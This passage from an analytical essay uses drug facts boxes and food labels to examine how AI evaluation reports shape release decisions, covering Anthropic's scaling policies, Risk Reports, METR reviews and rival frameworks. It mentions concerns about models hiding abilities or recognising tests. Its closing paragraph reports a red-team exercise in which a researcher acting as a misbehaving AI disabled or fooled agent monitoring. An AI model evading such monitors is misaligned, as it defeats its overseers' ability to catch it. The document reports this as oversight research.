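Trials of the drug facts box tested more directly whether ordinary readers can draw their own conclusions from evidence. The American physicians Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin designed the box as a one-page table of a drug's benefits and harms, with numbers and no recommendation. WNYC's *How Well Does A Drug Work?* describes a box for the sleeping pill Lunesta, which shows that people who took the drug fell asleep after 30 minutes and people who took a sugar pill after 45. Readers can then decide whether falling asleep 15 minutes sooner is worth the side effects.

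Schwartz, Woloshin and a colleague published two randomised trials in 2009. According to The Doctor Will See You Now, a health website, 231 people took part in a trial about heartburn drugs and 219 in one about heart drugs. All were aged 35 to 70. Each participant received advertisements for two drugs, with either the usual summary of medical information or facts boxes, and answered questions by post.

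The differences were very large, according to HealthDay's *Ads Featuring 'Drug Facts Box' Help Educate Consumers*, WNYC and Dartmouth Medicine.

| What participants got right | With facts boxes | With the usual summary |
|---|---|---|
| One heartburn drug was much more effective | 70% | 8% |
| The two heartburn drugs had similar side effects | 80% | 38% |
| Which heartburn drug to choose | 68% | About 30% |
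| How much a heart drug reduced risk | 72% | 9% |

Among people who received the usual summary for the heart drug, 65% overestimated its benefit at least tenfold. This is good evidence that most people, not just experts, can use clearly presented numerical results without a verdict.

The trials did not include a group that received a recommendation, so they don't show whether one would have worked better. It might have for heartburn, because one drug was much more effective and the side effects were similar, so nearly every reader should have chosen that drug. About a third of those with facts boxes didn't. Evidence without a recommendation is more useful when readers should make different choices, like the two deployers in the earlier example.

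The comparison also changed both the format and the information people received. *Risk communication in tables versus text*, a later trial of fact boxes, points out that most earlier studies did not give the comparison group the same information in another form. People with the usual summary may have done badly because it lacked the figures they needed, not because it was hard to read. Schwartz and Woloshin's team gave a similar explanation, writing, according to HCPLive, that most people without the data chose wrongly and most people with it chose correctly. For AI developers, this suggests that publishing the relevant results matters at least as much as presenting them attractively.

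Experts still disagree about how strong the evidence is. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System*, a 2026 review that Woloshin co-wrote, concludes that the fact box improves decisions. *Efficacy of Three Numerical Presentation Formats on Lay People's Comprehension* describes a guideline on health information that found only two small randomised trials of fact boxes and made no clear recommendation.

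### A comparison from food shopping

French researchers compared a single grade with more detailed labels in 60 supermarkets, some of which served as controls (Dubois, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2021, *Effects of front-of-pack labels on the nutritional quality of supermarket food purchases*). They labelled 1,266 products and tested four designs, including Nutri-Score, which gives each product one coloured letter from A to E, and a design with a separate colour for each of several nutrients. They then analysed about 1.7 million purchases.

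Nutri-Score worked best. It increased purchases of the healthiest third of products in each category by 14% but did not reduce purchases of less healthy products. Overall, it improved the nutritional quality of the labelled food people bought by only 2.5%. The labels' effects were, on average, 17 times smaller than in comparable laboratory studies.

The trial is good evidence that a simple grade can influence quick, routine choices more than a detailed label does. Someone buying bread may look at the packet for a few seconds, less time than Crisan's impatient analyst would spend on a model card. The trial is weaker evidence about a hospital that spends months choosing an AI system, because the hospital has time to read more than a grade.

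Food labels had less effect in shops than in laboratories, which is a reason to discount the AI label experiments too. Pfeuffer's participants saw little besides a picture, a logo, a label and sometimes a line of advertising. A real buyer would also consider the price, reviews and what friends own. Labels on AI products may lose less of their effect than food labels did, but their effect in a shop probably won't match their effect in an online survey.

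### What carries over to AI reports

The most useful feature of the drug facts box is the column for people who did not take the drug. An error rate for an AI model is hard to judge alone, and readers of benchmarks often ask how well people do on the same task. An evaluator could write a similar box for a model that drafts replies to customers' emails. The figures here are invented:

| For every 1,000 emails | Staff write the replies | The model drafts, staff check |
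|---|---|---|
| Replies that promise something the company doesn't offer | 5 | 20 |
| Staff time | 200 hours | 100 hours |

Per 1,000 emails, the model saves 100 hours and causes 15 extra false promises. If an hour of staff time costs $30, that saves $3,000, so the model is worth using only if a false promise costs less than $200 on average. A shop that loses $50 per false promise would gain $2,250, and an insurer that loses $500 would be $4,500 worse off. Both can use the same box, which contains no recommendation.

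However, one box can't cover every use of a general-purpose model. A drug facts box describes a drug for one medical condition, so a drug approved for several needs several boxes. Developers could publish boxes for a model's most common uses, but someone with an unusual task would still need a broader description of how the model fails.

A single grade is even harder to transfer to AI models. Nutri-Score applies a published formula to a food's contents, which stay the same until the manufacturer changes the recipe. No comparable formula exists for AI models, and their results also depend on the user's instructions and the software around the model. The people in the drug trials were choosing for themselves, but adopting a model can also affect people who had no part in the decision, such as the customers who receive the false promises.

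Schwartz and Woloshin made the Lunesta box from data held by the US Food and Drug Administration, but for many AI models, the most detailed results come from the developer, which also chose the tests. A well-designed box would make those results easier to understand, but it could also make weak ones look more authoritative.

The biggest difference is that many adopters can run their own tests. A company can try a model on 100 old emails in an afternoon, whereas a patient can't run a clinical trial before taking a pill. If the model makes a serious mistake in 5% of replies, the company has a 99% chance of seeing at least one. If the rate is one in 1,000, the chance is about 10%. An evaluator who has tested the model on 10,000 emails can tell the company about that rarer mistake and describe the kind of email that causes it, so the company can include more of those in its own trial.

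## How reports figured in release decisions

The developer that ordered a test usually has the most power to act on the result, because it can withhold the model. Stein-Perlman doubted in 2025 that results affected release decisions. Anthropic's record is the best place to check, because the company has published several versions of its rules and the reports it wrote under them, and has let outsiders examine some of the evidence.

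### Tying safeguards to test results

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy required the company to have certain safeguards in place if a model could do certain dangerous things. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) set one threshold at the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use weapons of mass destruction. A model that reached this threshold required AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, which combined defences against persistent misuse with enough security to stop criminals from stealing the model.

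If testers couldn't show that a model was well below the threshold, Anthropic would treat the model as having passed it. This rule applies Rudner's reasoning. Under it, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, although nobody had established that the model was dangerous.

But a company that writes its own rules can also loosen them. Outsiders had no say when version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy narrowed the security standard, in the same month that the company first applied ASL-3. Anthropic no longer had to protect its models against sophisticated insiders, whereas the previous version had exempted only highly sophisticated ones working for a hostile state. Anthropic argued, perhaps rightly, that the danger came mainly from large numbers of users getting around the filters, and that few employees could steal a model anyway.

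### Tests that could no longer settle the question

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. In the announcement, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), it credited the old rules with pushing it to build better filters, but admitted that the thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models now passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, though the results didn't strongly support the conclusion that the risk was high either.

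A test loses its value when harmless models start to pass it too. Suppose a dangerous model would pass 99% of the time and a harmless one 90% of the time. A tester who initially sees a 10% chance that a model is dangerous should raise that estimate only to about 11% if the model passes. A fail would lower the estimate to about 1%, but capable models no longer fail.

The obvious remedy is to test whether a model helps people do real laboratory work. Anthropic supported a trial of this kind, which Hong and colleagues published in February 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Between June and August 2025, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together resembled building a virus from its genetic material. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned about half of them to use AI models and the internet, and the rest to use the internet alone.

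In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group, a difference that chance easily explains. The AI group did better at growing cells (69% against 55%), but that difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance.

The result offers some reassurance about the models of mid-2025, but those percentages represent only four people in one group and five in the other. The 95% interval for the difference runs from roughly nine percentage points worse with AI to six points better, so AI could have nearly doubled the completion rate without the trial detecting it. The researchers would have needed about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling.

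The trial also came too late to establish whether the models Anthropic was then releasing gave significant help. By February 2026 the company had moved on to Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and it complained that stronger models are available by the time such studies finish. A finding of no significant help is weak evidence about a stronger model, whereas a clear finding that AI helped would have stayed useful, since later models would probably help at least as much.

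The threshold for AI research posed a similar problem. Under the old policy, if a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, the company had to argue in writing that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. Anthropic (2026) judged that Opus 4.6 hadn't reached the threshold, but said that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. The company had therefore promised to write a sabotage risk report for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold.

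METR, an outside evaluator, reviewed the sabotage report on Opus 4.6, and Anthropic sent METR a revised version three weeks after the first (METR, 2026). So the uncertain test result led to an extra report, and the outside review led to changes in that report's text.

### What Risk Reports add

Anthropic's new policy relies less on thresholds and more on arguments. It still lists thresholds, but it now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic does not unconditionally promise to meet the industry-wide standard if others don't. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected that the change broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions. The employee who led the rewrite responded to such concerns in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, saying that some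 of the old requirements had been distorting the company's safety work.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, requires the company's Risk Reports to describe each way its models could contribute to a catastrophe, the evidence about what the models can do and tend to do, and the safeguards and how well they work. The company must then estimate the remaining risk, for each threat and overall, and explain whether it thinks the benefits justify the risks.

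The last step means that a Risk Report can justify a release even if the risk is not low. In the formula for the two deployers, a larger benefit B also makes it worth accepting a higher probability of a flaw, but the same organisation gains B and loses L. Anthropic, however, weighs benefits to the world, and to its own mission, against harms that would fall mostly on other people.

The company may also argue that its models add little to the danger other companies' models pose. Suppose five developers each have a model with an independent 50% chance of helping a particular terrorist. The chance that at least one model helps is about 97%. If one developer withdraws its model, the chance falls only to about 94%. Each developer can truthfully report that its model adds about three percentage points, although together the five models make help almost certain. Anthropic partly guards against this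 by promising to admit when a model poses a large risk in absolute terms. If the comparison with rivals plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the report must be approved by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board.

In other cases the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision. They receive internal criticism of the draft before deciding, and tell the board and the trust afterwards. At least 200 employees must get the full report, which gives people with relevant knowledge a chance to object.

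Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. These reports overlap with its system cards, but Anthropic says it holds them to a higher standard of thoroughness. The longer schedule makes that easier, but it also means a Risk Report may arrive months after the decision it should inform. To fill this gap, Anthropic's policy requires a risk analysis when the company publicly releases a much more capable model. The system card can contain this analysis, so it often has to support the release decision.

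A Risk Report has a different advantage because it requires Anthropic to look back and report where its safeguards departed from earlier descriptions, and whether its decisions to use new models internally still look reasonable. It must also cover some models that Anthropic has never released publicly, which may have no system card.

Anthropic must seek external review only if a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits information that a reader would need to assess the conclusion. It must then give reviewers a nearly complete copy within a week of sending the report to its board, and ask them to publish comments within 30 days. The reviewers can embarrass the company, but they can't easily stop a release because they usually start after the chief executive has approved the report. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis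 by an AI policy research centre, welcomes the added transparency but notes that the system still relies largely on what the company reports about itself.

### Holding back Claude Mythos Preview

The clearest case of a developer withholding a model came in April 2026, when Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview but did not make the model generally available. The main reason given in the card was the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, which helps attackers as well as defenders. Anthropic gave selected organisations access for defensive work through a programme called Project Glasswing, and later extended access to about 150 more.

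One early user was the security company Palo Alto Networks, which also had access to other companies' latest models. According to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, the company reported that three weeks of analysis with these models matched a year of manual testing for weaknesses. Palo Alto Networks sells protection against hackers, so it has an interest in making them sound dangerous, but its account fits Anthropic's decision to give defenders a head start.

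Anthropic's managers apparently looked at what the model could do and decided that a general release was a bad idea. No capability threshold required this decision. Version 2.2 of the policy had listed cyberattacks only as an area to watch, and version 3.4 has thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, misaligned models and automated research, but none for cyberattacks. The February Risk Report couldn't have been the basis for the decision either, since it covered Opus 4.6 and less capable models.

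Supporters of flexible judgement can fairly count this as a success, because a policy limited to listed thresholds would have allowed the model's release. But it should also worry anyone who wants a binding rule, because nothing in the policy would have stopped Anthropic from releasing the model.

Anthropic also used an explanation of how its model behaves, along with the card's verdict that the model was too dangerous for general release. With the verdict alone, the company could have withheld the model from everyone. Because testers knew that the danger came from the model's ability to find flaws in software, Anthropic could see that people who maintain important software should have it first.

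There is good evidence that test results influenced Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos Preview. The company gave up sales to most of its customers, and its stated reason fits both what the testers found and who was given access. It may have had other reasons too, since a restricted launch can suit a company that lacks the computing power to serve everybody, and exclusivity is good publicity. Nobody outside Anthropic knows what it would have done if the results had been less alarming.

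### The August report

Anthropic's second *Risk Report* (2026) came out on 14 August. Its section on misaligned models makes the kind of argument that Stein-Perlman found missing a year earlier. It breaks the case into eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that unnoticed severe misalignment is very unlikely. Other claims concern whether the company would catch a misaligned model before it did catastrophic harm. Separate claims let a critic accept one and dispute another, which a bare statement that the risk is low would not allow. The section also lists ways it could be wrong, such as models recognising tests more often than Anthropic believes.

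The claims still use words such as "unlikely" and "somewhat likely". If one reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1% and another takes it to mean 5%, their estimates of the risk will differ by a factor of five even though both accept the same sentence.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the 186-page document, highlights what had changed since February. Anthropic had raised two of its four risk ratings, neither above "low". One was for misaligned models. The other was for help with known chemical and biological weapons, and Anthropic raised it because it had discovered an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that block dangerous content. During those months, readers had been relying on a safeguard that was weaker than the company thought. The requirement to look back made the gap public, but only after the company had noticed it.

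The section on automated research drew the most outside criticism. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR concluded that the February version did not adequately support its claim that catastrophic risk from this source was very low. In May, METR said it expected Anthropic to update the public version in response.

In August, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster but that it did not believe AI had doubled its pace, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR's researchers then spent 11 weeks with the company's internal data and interviewed its staff. They concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

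In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the report that the catastrophic risk from the models in use on 15 July was low. It disagreed about the threshold, which it thought those models had plausibly already crossed.

That disagreement matters because the policy requires a full external review of a heavily redacted report only if Anthropic itself concludes that a model has crossed the research threshold. If METR is right, the report might have required a review when it came out, but Anthropic's own judgement meant that it didn't. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, pointed out that the Long-Term Benefit Trust could have asked for a review anyway but hadn't done so by the time the report appeared. Anthropic deserves some credit for inviting METR in without being obliged to.

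### Deciding that the research threshold had been met

A company could meet Anthropic's threshold for AI research by having models that can replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. A doubling in the rate of AI progress would also meet the threshold if it is plausibly due in large part to AI doing the research. Anthropic only has to expect this doubling, not observe it.

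Progress compounds, so doubling its rate means making two years of progress in one. If computing power and better methods together made AI training nine times more effective in a normal year, doubling the rate would make it 9 × 9 = 81 times more effective. Doubling the rate of progress is much harder than making researchers twice as productive. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express reports that staff using Anthropic's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, while METR estimated that overall progress had roughly doubled.

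METR based its estimate partly on an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The company's policy sets the threshold at 2. Taken alone, the estimate implies a roughly 40% chance that the true figure is above that threshold. METR's broader judgement allowed for a figure between 1.3 and 3, and it attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI, as 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* recounts. METR could not determine by measurement whether the company had crossed the threshold, even with 11 weeks of unusual access.

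Anthropic's public position changed quickly that autumn.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Position on the research threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Risk Report | Not met |
| Early November | Amended prospectus for selling shares | "May imminently meet" it |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met it, though the assessment is uncertain |
| 10 November | Second amendment to the prospectus | Met, because of what the company expects from future models |

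Zinner (2026) notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the last two statements can both be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the company's overall rate of progress. Still, an investor who read only the prospectus and a customer who read only the system card would get very different impressions.

METR published its findings on 5 November, between the two versions of the prospectus. The next day, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the threshold already looked crossed, based on her reading of the public evidence (Cotra, 2026). Outside review may have prompted the second amendment, but Anthropic had other possible reasons for it. Anthropic had written "may imminently meet" before METR's report came out, and it had the same data as METR. It was also about to sell shares to the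 public, and a company that understates a risk in a prospectus can face lawsuits.

Under the old policy, the decision would have had heavier consequences. Version 2.2 had a comparable threshold for models that dramatically speed up AI progress and required at least enough security to stop a foreign government from stealing such a model. Anthropic had to specify the safeguards before training or deploying a model that reached the threshold. Version 3.4 lists roughly that level of security among its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic's own plan for the threshold includes ambitious security research, central records of all its important AI development, systematic tests of how its models behave, and Risk Reports with at least one outside reviewer.

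The policy requires Anthropic to delay in only a few circumstances. For example, if Anthropic has a model past the research threshold and clear evidence that no rival will soon have one, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It may also choose to pause at any time. The November decision did not stop the release of Mythos 5.2.

It is unclear whether the decision requires outside review. The rule applies when Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed the threshold, but the filing is based on models the company expects to build. Anthropic should probably treat its next Risk Report as covered by the rule, though the wording leaves some room to argue that it isn't.

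### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of Anthropic's first one. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts dangerous abilities into two levels, "High" and "Critical". Forecasting AI Futures' *AI and Biological Risk* compares these levels with Anthropic's thresholds. Under the April 2025 version of the framework, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model at the High level, and also during development for a model at the Critical level. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders, who decide. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable safeguards, a provision whose reasoning is much like Anthropic's about rivals.

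OpenAI's reports on biology fit this procedure fairly well. In spring 2025, OpenAI judged o3 to be just below the High level. When it released GPT-5 that summer, it had filters against help with biological weapons, which Anthropic counts among the defences similar to its own. Outsiders also test some of OpenAI's models before release, as METR did with GPT-5.6 Sol, according to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026). A test at that stage could delay a release, but a review of a finished Risk Report usually comes too late to do so.

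Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines Critical Capability Levels and sets an alert below each one so that the company has time to prepare. Under the September 2025 version, if a model reaches one of these levels, company managers must approve a written argument that the risk is acceptable before an external launch. In spring 2025, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview had passed its early alert for cyberattacks. Tech Policy Press' *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* discusses this as a sign that companies were approaching their own limits. Google released the model, which was consistent with its framework because the alert calls for preparation rather than a halt. However, a customer would have seen no difference in whether or when the model became available.

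### What the cases have in common

The cases fall into three groups according to what a person outside the company could observe.

| Visible result | Case | Evidence that testing played a part |
|---|---|---|
| Release withheld | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | The card gives cyber skills as the main reason, and defenders got access first |
| Safeguards added | Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Tests could not rule out dangerous biological ability, and the policy then required ASL-3 |
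| Safeguards added | GPT-5, summer 2025 | OpenAI's previous reports had put its models close to the High level |
| No visible change to the release | Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, spring 2025 | The model passed an early alert meant to prompt preparation |
| No visible change to the release | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Doubts about the research threshold led to an extra report, which METR then reviewed |
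| No visible change to the release | Claude Mythos 5.2, November 2026 | Anthropic decided that it had met the research threshold but released the model |

Stein-Perlman's doubt was therefore too strong about safeguards but at least partly right about releases. Testing has more often changed the conditions under which people can use a model than whether they can use it. This makes commercial sense because a filter adds a small expense to each request, while holding back a model means losing all the revenue from its sales.

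These are prominent cases from three companies, so percentages based on them would be misleading. The public record also underrepresents models that companies withheld, because developers usually write a system card when they release a model. If a company abandons a model or delays it by two months because of a test, there may be no public document. Mythos Preview is an exception because Anthropic published a card for it anyway.

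A company can also use a model heavily without releasing it to the public. METR found three unreleased Anthropic models, Models 2, 3 and 4, that had finished training between July and October 2026. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic was holding them back because of test results, because they were unfinished or because they were too expensive to offer. But employees were already using the best of them for research. Giving a model to the company's researchers is the release decision that matters most for the risk that AI speeds up its own development, and customers don't see it.

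The August Risk Report covered Model 2 but not the later two models, which came after its cut-off date. Under the policy, Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses much greater risks of this kind than any model it has analysed in public.

Outside reviewers can't always publish the evidence they see. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

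That concern is reasonable, since a public explanation of why AI research is speeding up could make the danger worse. But it leaves the public with METR's verdict and little of the reasoning behind it, so METR's independence matters a great deal. METR takes no payment for this work, though the companies give it access to their models. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of METR's October review of the section on misaligned models, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. The reviewers expected different terms in future.

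Access to a company can reveal things that reading its reports would not. A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI, and managed to disable or fool the software that monitors the company's AI agents with only modest effort. The software would have detected the plan almost immediately if it had been able to read the researcher's private notes. METR concluded that current models would find the same thing very hard, because the company can monitor their written reasoning. A Risk Report could accurately list this monitoring as a safeguard, and its readers would have no way of knowing how heavily it depended on access to that reasoning.
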